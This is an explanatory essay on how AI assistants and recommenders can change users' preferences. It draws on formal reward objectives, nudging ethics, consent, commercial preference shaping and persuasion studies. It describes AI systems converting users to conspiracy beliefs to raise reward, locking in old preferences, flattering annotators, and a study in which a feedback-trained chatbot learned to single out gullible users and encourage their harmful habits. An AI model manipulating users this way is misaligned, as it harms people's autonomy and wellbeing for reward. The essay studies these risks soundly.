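The system should never show Bob conspiracy theories if his original outlook is the standard, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, but it should always show them if the standard is his outlook as a conspiracy theorist. No policy is best by both standards, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Real-time reward scores each step by the outlook the person has at that step:

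Σ R(θ_t, t)

This objective has an obvious appeal, since the present self is the one living through the moment. But it gives the system a reason to convert Bob. The first showing scores −100, because he still has his original outlook, and each later one scores +100:

| Horizon | Always doing nothing | Always showing the theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
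| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

If an assistant is rewarded for satisfying the preferences a person has at each moment, it can gain by influencing those preferences once it plans at least three steps ahead. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

A defender of real-time reward could reply that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we can add up scores over time and compare them between outlooks, and philosophers dispute both. Having the original Bob score the change more negatively as the horizon grows wouldn't help either, because the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response, and the two would keep adjusting their scores forever.

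Another of their examples is harder to defend. A person originally scores inaction 5 and influence 0, but after changing scores them 25 and 20. The person prefers inaction by 5 points both times. Over ten steps, however, doing nothing earns 50 in real-time reward, while influencing the person until the last step earns 185, because the changed person scores both options higher. An assistant maximising real-time reward would therefore keep doing something that the person opposes both before and after the change.

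### Judging by the first self or the last

For the other objectives, we can reuse the earlier numbers for Mira's two outlooks: 2.4 for an evening of pop and 1.0 for jazz as a pop lover, and 2.0 and 3.4 as a jazz lover. Suppose Mira practises on her own during the day and comes to love jazz after ten evenings, no matter what the assistant plays. Over 20 evenings, three possible playlists score as follows:

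| Playlist | Scored by the pop lover | Scored by the jazz lover | Scored by her outlook each evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop throughout | 48 | 40 | 44 |
| Ten of pop, then ten of jazz | 34 | 54 | 58 |
| Jazz throughout | 20 | 68 | 44 |

Under real-time reward, the assistant switches from pop to jazz when Mira changes. Initial reward uses the outlook she had at the start:

Σ R(θ₀, t)

The assistant then plays pop throughout and ignores the change. Final reward uses the outlook she has at the end:

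Σ R(θ_H, t)

It makes the assistant play jazz from the first evening, including on ten evenings when Mira would rather hear pop, because she will approve when she looks back.

Final reward is based on the idea that people judge better in hindsight, but it encourages influence even more than real-time reward does. In Bob's case, influencing him increases the system's reward even if it plans only one step ahead. If the system does nothing, Bob keeps his original outlook and scores the step at 10, but if it shows him a theory, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores it at 100.

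In a more ordinary case from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant that maximises her eventual satisfaction could learn that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up eating badly and truly satisfied, which would have horrified her earlier self. They suggest that the standard RLHF procedure resembles optimising final reward, because annotators score a response after reading it. This would help explain why chatbots learn to flatter people, although the comparison relies on several simplifying assumptions about how annotators' views change.

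### The reluctant poet and reward lock-in

Optimising initial reward can still lead an assistant to influence a person's preferences. This objective looks safer than it is because the assistant seems to gain nothing by changing preferences that its objective ignores. A designer might use it by learning a person's reward function once and then training the assistant to maximise it. Carroll and colleagues show how influence can still arise with an example adapted from Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he doesn't pursue it when left alone. His assistant could motivate him to, but once he lived as a poet he would hate it.

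Under initial reward, the assistant gets Derek to become a poet and keeps encouraging him to remain one. As a poet, he scores each step at −10, so 20 steps total −200 by his outlook at the time. By his original outlook, every step is still a success. We can make the damage as large as we like by lowering the scores he gives as a poet.

The example is a problem for the argument that assistance needs a fixed standard. A fixed standard doesn't stop Derek from changing, since fulfilling his original ambition makes him lose it, and the assistant then goes on serving a wish he no longer has.

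The more familiar danger is reward lock-in, in which the assistant holds a person to the preferences they had when it learned them. If the assistant first learns Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, optimising his initial reward means showing him conspiracy theories forever. If he happens to return to his original outlook, the best policy under that objective is to convert him again. Retraining the assistant periodically may not help, because Bob will still express the preferences it has maintained.

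Lock-in can also involve physical obstruction. In a simulated cooking game, a human player and a robot deliver soup together. At first, the human enjoys only delivering plates, but doing a task makes them enjoy it more. Delivering one onion would split their interest evenly between onions and plates, and they might then plan to deliver fewer plates. A robot that maximises their initial reward therefore has an incentive to stop them from putting an onion in a pot, even when adding the onion would raise the score.

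Mira's assistant could have a similar incentive if she chose the music herself on some evenings. Each time she picked jazz after her change, the total, measured by her original outlook, would fall by 1.4. The assistant could avoid this loss by making the jazz she practises with harder to find. An objective that only ignored her new taste would do less harm than one that gave the assistant a reason to prevent it.

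### Why neither a long nor a short horizon removes the incentive

Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to an inaction baseline, which is how the person's reward function would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Formally, the baseline is the probability of each possible sequence of cognitive states, θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, if the AI always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes any of these probabilities. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person. The definition includes side effects, so the assistant need not be aiming to change anyone.

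Suppose that Mira can't manage the project alone. She will come to love jazz only if the assistant plays it on ten evenings in a row, and otherwise she will remain a pop lover. Over n evenings, the two courses earn this much real-time reward:

Playing pop throughout: 2.4n

Playing jazz throughout: 10 × 1.0 + 3.4 × (n − 10)

The totals are equal at 24 evenings, and jazz is ahead from 25 onwards. An assistant that plans over 20 evenings would refuse to help, while one that plans over 30 would help. The second assistant would change her taste even if she had never asked it to, because her wish to love jazz isn't part of the calculation.

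Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with a finite number of states, two reward functions, no randomness and no way back once the person has changed. If the best long-run average of real-time reward is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy brings about the change when the horizon is long enough. Any reward lost in changing the person is lost only once, while the gain grows with each extra step and eventually exceeds that loss.

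We might respond by making the assistant short-sighted. Myopic reward considers only the current step:

R(θ_t, t)

When Mira practises alone, a myopic assistant plays pop until she changes and jazz afterwards. When she needs its help, it never helps, because jazz always scores lower than pop on the first evening. It would also leave Bob alone if he started with his original outlook, but it would still push Derek into poetry, because his present self wants that.

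Some influence increases reward immediately. In another example, a recommender chooses between news and clickbait. Clickbait brings more reward at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned and less satisfied with later recommendations. A system that plans one step ahead will always choose clickbait, but one that plans further ahead will keep the user's trust by avoiding it until the final step, when there is no future reward left to lose. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough for the system to learn how to make people addicted.

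It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Carroll and colleagues prove that a recommender can arrive at the same policy as long-term planning, even if it seems to consider only a single choice. This happens when the recommender chooses each video by predicting the viewing time for the whole session, its operators repeatedly deploy it, collect new data and retrain the predictions, and those predictions are accurate enough.

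### Preferences the person would have had anyway

Natural-shifts reward uses the inaction baseline as the standard. At each step, it weights every outlook by the probability that the person would have had it by then without the AI:

Σ P(θ_t = θ under inaction) · R(θ, t), summed over all steps t and cognitive states θ

The objective takes account of preference changes that Mira would make on her own, but not those that she needs the assistant's help to make. If she practises alone, the baseline moves from pop to jazz, and the assistant plays jazz. If she needs ten evenings of help, the baseline stays with pop, and the assistant plays pop even if she has told it that she wants to love jazz and asked for its help.

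Natural-shifts reward doesn't distinguish unaided changes that are a person's own from those that aren't. The would-be student put off university by the fees would lose interest without any AI, and the contented addict may have acquired the craving without one. Both changes would then be part of the baseline and count as much as Mira's. An assistant that uses the baseline as its standard can also still influence people, because Derek's natural outlook is the ambitious one, and serving it still makes him a poet.

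Constrained real-time reward rules out influence explicitly:

maximise Σ R(θ_t, t), using only policies that leave the probabilities of θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … as they would be under inaction

The assistant can follow Mira's change if she practises alone, but it can't help her practise. It also leaves Bob and Derek alone. But nearly every recommendation from a music service could affect someone's taste a little, so a strict reading of the constraint would allow very few of them.

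Both objectives also depend on what counts as inaction. A music service could stop recommending, play songs at random or repeat whatever Mira played last, and her taste might develop differently under each. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They advise particular caution about influence where inaction is hard to define.

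### Choosing one reward function in advance

Privileged reward uses a single outlook, θ*, that the designer considers correct:

Σ R(θ*, t)

This objective can express the corruption view. If θ* is Mira's outlook as a pop lover, the assistant plays pop throughout and scores her love of jazz as a mistake. Initial reward gives Mira the same playlist, but only because the assistant met her before she changed, whereas privileged reward could require pop no matter when they met. A designer could equally set θ* to her outlook as a jazz lover, or to the ideal outlook that coherent extrapolated volition describes. The formula doesn't determine which outlook to use, and an assistant that uses Derek's ambition as θ* will still make him miserable.

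None of the eight objectives captures the respect view. Real-time reward follows Mira's change, but it would also follow the change if the music service had manipulated her. Natural-shifts reward excludes the manipulation, but it also excludes any help she asked for. To separate these cases, an objective would need information about how the change happened and what she wanted beforehand.

The framework allows such an objective because a designer can score a whole history of events and cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues prove that we can turn any DR-MDP with a chosen objective into an ordinary MDP with one fixed reward function, provided that the state records everything that has happened so far. That fixed function could reward playing pop until she has deliberately changed, and jazz afterwards. The proof works for every objective, so a defender of the corruption view can't use it to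 support one that favours pop.

### Improvements that every outlook accepts

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, avoids choosing between outlooks. UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π has this property if

expected Σ R(θ, t) under π ≥ expected Σ R(θ, t) under inaction, for every reachable θ

ParetoUD selects a Pareto-efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one outlook without being worse by another. It compares policies only within each outlook, so nobody has to decide how a pop lover's 2.4 compares with a jazz lover's 3.4. Carroll and colleagues see the requirement as generalising Pettigrew's condition that people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it.

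This works well, for example, when Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they chose, but staying stuck is the worst outcome under all of Taylor's possible outlooks. The assistant may therefore encourage either choice.

A person's original and later outlooks often conflict. In Bob's case, inaction is the only policy that passes. If Mira practises alone and would otherwise choose her own music, inaction gives ten evenings of pop and ten of jazz. Swapping an evening of one for the other adds 1.4 by one outlook and subtracts 1.4 by the other, so the assistant can only make changes that are improvements by both outlooks, such as finding better recordings. If she needs its help to change, every evening of jazz makes things worse by her original outlook, so the assistant can't help at all.

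The criterion gets stricter as more outlooks become reachable, because an action must be acceptable under all of them. An assistant that could turn Mira into someone who hates all music would have to satisfy that outlook too, even if it never changed her that way. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the objective is often too conservative. They suggest that if no action passes, designers should reconsider whether to build the system.

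ParetoUD can also permit questionable influence. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. By making him anxious about dehydration, an assistant can get him to aim for three and drink two. ParetoUD recommends this because two units is better than one under every outlook. But his score under the outlook he has at the time falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still missing his target. The criterion checks how the assistant's policy scores under each possible outlook, but not how satisfied he will be under the one he ends up with.

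The table compares all eight objectives. Bob, Derek and Mira begin with their original outlooks, and the assistant plans at least three steps ahead for Bob, except under myopic reward.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Mira practises alone | Mira needs help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Pop, then jazz | Helps if the horizon is at least 25 evenings |
| Final | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step | Jazz throughout | Helps |
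| Initial | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Pop throughout | Doesn't help |
| Natural-shifts | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Pop, then jazz | Doesn't help |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Pop, then jazz | Doesn't help |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Pop, then jazz | Doesn't help |
| Privileged | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Pop or jazz throughout | Depends on θ* |
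| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Keeps her own mix of genres | Doesn't help |

Under most of the objectives, the assistant doesn't help Mira because her reward functions score only the music and leave out her wish to love jazz. Suppose that in week three she scored each future evening by the taste she would have by then. Ten evenings of practice followed by 20 of enjoyment would be worth 78 to her, compared with 72 for 30 evenings of pop. Helping her would then be better than inaction by both her original and later outlooks, so ParetoUD would allow it. Carroll and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest letting reward functions score changes from one reward function to another, which would represent people's higher-order preferences directly.

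### The same numbers with a different story

The most important result for the dispute about corruption comes from an example that keeps the numbers from Bob's but changes the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then scores further nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. When energetic, she also wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired in future, although she knows she won't want it then.

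The two cases have the same states, actions, transitions and rewards, so any objective that depends only on these leads to the same behaviour in both. Yet many people would say that the system should leave Bob alone and the trainer should nudge Diana. If they are right, no such objective can be correct in both cases. Choosing privileged reward with the original outlook for Bob and the later outlook for Diana would rely on our own opinion of conspiracy theories and exercise.

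People may disagree about Diana. She may have good reason to rest, and a trainer that ignores her may be paternalistic. This disagreement doesn't justify the formalism, because the scores don't determine who is right. Mira's case would have the same structure as Bob's if we gave it the same scores, with the pop lover in place of Bob's original outlook and the jazz lover in place of the conspiracy theorist. We could then describe the change as a music service wearing down her resistance or as an assistant supporting her project, with the same scores in both cases.

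One objection is that the model omits facts that would distinguish the two cases. Conspiracy theories are usually false, and Diana may have installed the trainer because she wanted someone to push her. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but argue that designers will rarely include everything that matters, and that learning methods could easily give the same scores to cases that call for opposite treatment. Even with a complete description, the designer would still have to decide which of the added facts make a change legitimate, which is the question the earlier tests of autonomy try to answer.

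Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't tell from behaviour alone which reward function someone has. The comparison between Bob and Diana shows that the difficulty remains even if we know every reward function a person could have and exactly how each action would change the one they have. A better preference learner could therefore predict Mira's change perfectly and still have no basis for calling it corruption.

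### What later work has added

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the concern from individuals to societies, whose values can shift through cultural drift, generational change or sudden changes in circumstances. It also points out that personalisation doesn't remove the assumption of fixed preferences. A personalised assistant may fit Mira much better than a general one, but if it optimises for its current estimate of her preferences, it still makes no allowance for her to change.

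In *HorizonBench*, Li and colleagues tested whether assistants can detect a change in a user's preferences. Giving language models retrieval and memory tools did not recover the accuracy they lost when preferences changed. The tools could find only what the user had said, and the user never stated the new preference. Real-time reward would be difficult to apply with such a model, because the assistant would often be wrong about the person's current outlook.

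Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as governing how AI systems affect the development of preferences, not just choosing whose preferences to satisfy. This approach still has to distinguish good changes from bad ones. Keswani and colleagues encountered this problem in their kidney-allocation study, where some participants became more consistent over time and based their later decisions on fewer features of the patients. An AI should follow the later answers if these participants had worked out what mattered to them, but the earlier ones if they had simply stopped weighing all the information.

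## Changes that the assistant helps to bring about

Mira's project was her own idea, and she did the practising. But an assistant that chooses much of what someone hears will often contribute to changes in their taste, and sometimes start them. Such a change can still be self-directed even though the assistant helped. A piano teacher may plan every lesson, for example, and the pupil's growing love of Bach can still be the pupil's own.

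### From a course she asks for to a taste that makes money

Suppose Mira could move from pop to jazz in four ways. In the first, she tells the assistant that she wants to love jazz and asks for a ten-week course. In the second, she has never thought about jazz, but the assistant suggests a course and she accepts. In the third, the assistant says nothing and moves jazz a little higher in her playlist each week. In the fourth, it does the same because the service pays lower licence fees for jazz.

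| Case | Who set the goal | Does she know? | Can she stop? | Whose interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She asks for a course | Mira | Yes | Yes, at any lesson | Hers |
| The assistant suggests one | The assistant, then Mira if she adopts it | Yes | Yes | Depends on why it suggested jazz |
| It quietly reorders her playlist | The assistant | No | She can skip tracks, but doesn't know what she is resisting | Unclear |
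| It profits from her new taste | The service | No | As above | Mainly the service's |

The course Mira asks for is as self-directed as practising alone. In *The citizen choice architect*, Reijula and Hertwig (2020) describe how people can use nudging techniques on themselves. They note that in many countries the law doesn't let people make binding agreements with their future selves, such as banning themselves from casinos. Mira might ask the assistant to start every morning with jazz, for example. She doesn't need that request to be binding, because her freedom to stop is part of what makes the change hers.

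When the assistant suggests the course, what happens before Mira accepts matters a lot. Friends suggest new music all the time. If Mira tries a lesson, thinks about it and decides that she wants to love this music, she has made the goal her own. If the assistant raises the subject every evening until she gives in, her agreement is much weaker evidence that she wants the change.

The quiet reordering does not meet the definition of self-directed change, because Mira neither intended the change nor worked for it. This is true even if she had privately wished to love jazz, since her wish would have come true by luck. But she could have told the assistant to move her towards jazz gradually without pointing out which songs it had swapped. She would then be like Colburn's person who openly hires an expert in covert methods. So whether she knows about the plan matters more than whether she notices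 each step.

The assistant may or may not profit in any of these cases. It might earn a commission on the course Mira asked for, or reorder her playlist only because it predicts that she would enjoy jazz. Music teachers earn money from their pupils' enthusiasm, and we don't usually think this makes the enthusiasm less genuine. But profit gives the service a motive to hide its influence, make stopping difficult and choose a goal that Mira wouldn't have chosen.

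Requiring assistants to have no influence wouldn't solve the problem, because some influence is unavoidable. A playlist has to be in some order, and Kanwal and Tran argue that systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral. They propose that an assistant's influence should stay within limits that rule out manipulation and should leave people more capable of acting for themselves. People's values should also remain coherent, endorsed on reflection and grounded in accurate beliefs. The course could meet all these standards. The secret reordering might produce a taste that Mira endorses, but it would break the rule against manipulation.

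### Preferences about how preferences change

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They define a preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that makes someone like or dislike something. If the reordered playlist makes Mira start to like jazz, it has changed her preferences even if she would still call herself a pop fan. They judge separately whether the change was permissible, partly by looking at two other kinds of preference.

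They call higher-order preferences "meta-preferences". Preference-change preferences are about how a person wants their preferences to form. Mira might want to love jazz but not want anyone to influence her taste in secret. The quiet reordering would then satisfy her meta-preference but violate her preference-change preference.

Franklin and colleagues collect several proposals about manipulation without giving a single definition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes that influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. Another proposal is to avoid "sludge", such as needless delays that discourage people from doing what is in their interest. Franklin and colleagues also cite a draft of the EU's AI Act that prohibited subliminal techniques if they materially distorted someone's behaviour and caused harm. They conclude that people have strong reason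 to want influences on their preferences that are not manipulative, are meant to serve their interests and help them towards their own goals.

The distinction works well for the secret reordering, but an assistant must apply it with some care. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Mira adores pop and once remarked that she wished she understood jazz, the assistant shouldn't rearrange all her evenings. Preference-change preferences can also change. After a year of personalised suggestions, Mira might no longer mind secret ones, and we could ask whether that tolerance was her own, just as we asked about her taste.

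Franklin and colleagues also describe three influences on preferences: what people are able to do, what they actually do, and the environment in which they choose. A jazz course mainly improves Mira's ability, for instance by teaching her to follow a solo. Reordering the playlist changes her environment and, through it, what she plays. Once Mira can follow a solo, she is better able to judge jazz for herself, and may decide that most of it is dull. Repeated exposure can also train her ear, so the two methods overlap, but only the course is designed to give her that ability.

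### "As judged by themselves"

A nudge steers people towards an option by changing how a choice is presented, without removing the other options. Thaler and Sunstein's test for a nudge is whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) sorts the cases into three categories.

In the first, people already have a clear preference and the nudge helps them act on it. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medicine, so he is glad when his doctor sends reminders. In the second, people have a problem with self-control. Ted wants to stop smoking, and the disturbing pictures on cigarette packets help him. The test works well for Luke and Ted, who approve of the nudge before and after. Mira is in Ted's position when she is tired halfway through her project and the assistant reminds her why she started.

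In the third category, the nudge produces the preference. Mary's insurer enrols her automatically in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it to the alternatives. If the insurer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have preferred that one. Both nudges pass the test. Sunstein accepts that the test doesn't settle which nudge is better, though it still rules out any nudge whose result Mary would dislike. To decide, we may have to compare how well off she would be under each plan, or find out which plan informed people actively choose.

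An assistant would often face cases like Mary's. If Mira has no view about jazz or folk, it might lead her to love either, and she would be pleased with the result. Knowing what other informed listeners choose wouldn't help much, because their tastes differ. The order in which she encounters the options may matter most in such cases. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) discusses research by Dana Carney and Mahzarin Banaji on people's tendency to choose the first option they encounter, and notes that people do this when they have no strong preference beforehand.

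Sunstein also surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% said they had some problem with self-control. This is some evidence that people would welcome help with lapses, but it doesn't show that they want help acquiring tastes they have never thought about.

L. A. Paul and Sunstein later found a more serious problem with the test. In an example from Pettigrew, a government covertly pressures a person into adopting a child, and the nudge passes the test only because it changed the values by which that person judges it.

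Asking the question more carefully doesn't help. Pettigrew recommends asking people whether they are glad someone nudged them, as well as whether they are glad of their choice, because some people would rather make their own mistakes. But this parent is glad of both. Imagining the parent fully informed and free of bias, as Pettigrew thinks the test requires, doesn't help either, because the parent isn't making a mistake about anything. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test is indeterminate for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They suggest that comparing people's welfare might settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether the lives are comparable.

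The same objection applies to Mira's gladness about jazz if the service produced it. Her gladness is reasonable evidence that she enjoys her evenings now, but poor evidence that the service was entitled to change her taste in secret, because the service could have made her similarly glad about folk.

### Approval at both times

An obvious fix is to require the person's approval both before and after the nudge. This rules out the secret pressure to adopt, because the person would have objected beforehand. It also rules out secretly turning a contented pop fan into a jazz lover, but allows the assistant to help someone who wants to love jazz and is later glad that she does.

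Pettigrew shows that approval at both times is still not enough. In the case called Unhappy Parent, someone slightly prefers having a child to staying child-free, and would keep that preference as a parent. But parenthood would make them value their life much less overall:

| When the person judges | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

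The person prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards it passes the repaired test. But becoming a parent would take them from a life they value at 120 to one they value at 12. If they stayed child-free, they would regret it only slightly.

Pettigrew's solution is to use the weighted average of selves. If the present self has a weight of 3/4 and the future self 1/4, becoming a parent scores

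3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99

Staying child-free scores 120, because the person's values would not change. The nudge is therefore illegitimate.

The same method gives a surprising result in Pettigrew's other case, Happy Parent. This person values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, parenthood scores

3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38

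Staying child-free scores 12, so the nudge is now legitimate. The original test had trouble with this kind of case. With these numbers, the present self would need about 97% of the weight to make the nudge illegitimate. Pettigrew accepts that governments may sometimes nudge people into experiences that transform their values, but only if the government has good evidence of how much weight the person gives, or would give, to each self, and the average favours the nudge both before and after it.

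This repair will not satisfy someone who objected to the nudge because it went against the person's present wishes. It also takes account of covert methods only if one of the selves cares about them. For Mira, the calculation is the same as in the theory of chosen preferences, where becoming a jazz lover scored higher only if her present outlook had a weight below about 0.42. Below that weight, the assistant could nudge her even though she had no wish to change. A service that makes money from jazz would therefore have an incentive to estimate the weight as that low.

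Pettigrew also argues that when people haven't settled what they want, a government may nudge them towards an end they would have chosen if they had thought about it, but not towards one they would have rejected. Pettigrew's reason is that a government has too much power over people's lives to be allowed to shape their ends, as it would by putting party propaganda in schools. A company whose assistant chooses music, news and advice for millions of people has some of the same power, so the argument extends to it, even though any one playlist is trivial.

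### Asking beforehand

These tests are hypothetical. Nobody asks the parent in ideal conditions, and a government often can't practically ask each citizen before a nudge. But an assistant talks to its user every day and can easily ask whether she would like to get into jazz, which is better than guessing what she would have said.

Consent beforehand separates the cases on the scale fairly well. Mira consents to the course she asks for and to the suggested one if she accepts it freely, but not to the secret reordering. Requiring consent also rules out the covert adoption, no matter how happy the parent is later. But Mira's consent can be flawed, because she doesn't yet know what loving jazz will be like and so can't fully understand what she is agreeing to. This matters less if she can stop at any lesson, because she can reconsider as she finds out, which a parent can't do after adopting.

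Another difficulty is that people's answers may depend on how the question is worded. Kanwal and Tran cite classic experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. More people would probably agree to "explore richer music" than to let an assistant try to change their taste. Accepting a long page of terms when installing the assistant would be even weaker consent, since the terms wouldn't tell Mira which change she was agreeing to.

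Requiring consent for every influence would be too strict. Sunstein gives the example of Jonathan, who liked to talk on the phone while driving. Vivid warnings changed his mind, and he now can't imagine why anyone would do it. He never asked for the warnings, but they were open and drew his attention to a real danger. An assistant could likewise mention that a jazz festival is coming to town without asking permission, but it needs permission for a sustained effort to change what Mira likes.

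A preference can still have authority even if the influence that produced it was wrong. The government should not have manipulated the parent, but nobody would call the parent's love for the child an error to correct. If Mira's assistant finds that its own playlist changed her taste, it should tell her what happened and let her decide, since refusing to play jazz would not put things right. Its designers should not count her new satisfaction as a success when they train the system, because that would reward it for changing people without asking.

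### Telling a changed taste from a changed playlist

The fourth case on the scale, where the service profits, is an example of what Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, call preference shaping. They distinguish it from three more visible kinds of commercial influence: naming a product, framing information in its favour, and steering the user towards an action such as clicking a link. They measure influence by comparing what happens with and without the intervention:

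P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the choice of a particular product, u is the user's preferences, c is the context and π is the intervention. The symbol ∅ means no intervention, which plays much the same role as an inaction baseline. An intervention that shapes preferences works by changing u into some new state, u′:

P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | u′, c) · P(u′ | u, c), summed over the possible states u′

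Suppose that 5% of listeners like Mira would become jazz lovers within a year anyway, and that quietly reordering their playlists raises this to 50%. Jazz lovers pick jazz 80% of the time, and pop lovers pick it 20% of the time. On average, these listeners would pick jazz 23% of the time without the reordering and 50% with it, so the reordering's influence is 27 percentage points.

The service could produce the same 27-point rise without changing anyone's taste, if enough people play whatever comes first. A study that measures choices only while the influence is operating can't distinguish this effect from a change in taste. To find out which had happened, the service would need to restore the old order and wait. Jazz would fall back to 23% if only the order mattered, but stay near 50% if tastes had changed.

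Qiu and Mei found that, as of May 2026, the major assistants that carried advertising labelled it and kept it separate from their answers, and that Anthropic had promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising. They say there is limited direct evidence that real products shape users' preferences for commercial ends. They are concerned partly because people can't discount an influence they don't notice. They cite Tang and colleagues (2025), who found that 49% of users could not detect adverts woven into a chatbot's answers, and Salvi and colleagues (2026), who found that persuasion by a language model nearly tripled how often people chose sponsored products. These results are about what people notice and choose, and someone can buy a sponsored product once without their tastes changing.

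An assistant with long-term memory could have a more lasting effect. Qiu and Mei point out that a commercial signal stored there can affect every later session and never expire. If Mira's assistant stored a note that she prefers a particular record label, the assistant would keep recommending that label, and her listening would increasingly seem to confirm the note.

### Persuasion experiments

The experiments Qiu and Mei review show that language models can change people's minds on a range of subjects. In a preregistered experiment, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) used a model to write equally accurate articles with different emphases, which shifted readers' policy attitudes and emotional responses. Bai and colleagues (2025) found that a model's messages changed policy attitudes about as much as messages from ordinary people. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that conversations with a model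 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. According to Fisher and colleagues (2025) and Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), biased models and writing assistants can shift opinions even against a person's existing partisanship.

The conspiracy experiment is about beliefs. Attitudes to policy are closer to preferences, but they also depend on beliefs about what a policy will do. A reader who learns that a tax would pay for hospitals may come to support it without caring more about hospitals. In the terms used for Mira, this is closer to discovery than to real change.

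The experiment on emphasis is more suggestive, because directing attention to one aspect of a policy could make that aspect matter to a reader for the first time, which is how preferences change in Dietrich and List's model. But readers of articles with different emphases may also have learned different facts. Together the experiments make it plausible that an assistant could change what its users want, and Qiu and Mei interpret work of this kind the same way. The researchers chose the direction of influence in each experiment, so the results can't show how well an assistant helps people make changes that those people chose themselves.

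### Distorted values in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on Anthropic's consumer service during one week in December 2025. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not authentically theirs, or act against their own values. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

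Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two each occurred in 0.01% to 0.1%. Moderate or severe risks were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. The pattern most relevant to preferences was users asking the assistant to decide what was right or wrong, or whether they were good people.

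Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that these risks had led to harm. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that the assistant wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgements.

That zero is hard to interpret. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's own values, so the researchers relied on signs such as regret, and they saw only one conversation at a time. A person whose values had changed completely would feel no regret, and the parent whom the government manipulated would show no sign of distortion either. Like the "as judged by themselves" test, regret can therefore miss the cases where influence on values was most successful. Sharma and colleagues say that their figures are probably underestimates.

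Their definition of distortion also compares a judgement with the person's existing values, which they define as guiding principles that hold across many situations. They think people must discover these values for themselves. The definition fits a user who unthinkingly adopts the assistant's opinion of a friend's behaviour, but it gives no way to classify someone who asks for help in becoming more patient and succeeds.

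In the study, signs of actual harm were more common when users were strongly attached to the assistant, relied on it heavily, treated it as an authority or were in a vulnerable state. The association was strongest for attachment and authority. These are correlations, so we can't tell whether attachment made people easier to influence or whether people in difficulty were more likely both to become attached and to act on bad advice. Sharma and colleagues add that deferring to someone is not always harmful, and that adults sometimes choose to do it. A user who asks the assistant to push her through a jazz course is choosing to defer.

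Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may conflict with people's long-term interests, though the ratings might also reflect a real wish to defer. Either way, developers who train a model on such ratings could encourage the behaviour.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users and supply the feedback. Within a few rounds, the model had learned to do harmful things that earned good ratings.

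In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and some rewarded it for encouraging them. When only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to identify them from descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on it. It encouraged those users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

Averages can hide influence of this kind. Suppose a music service raised the share of jazz by 60 percentage points among the most suggestible 2% of its listeners and had no effect on anyone else. The overall share would rise by only 1.2 points, which the service could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

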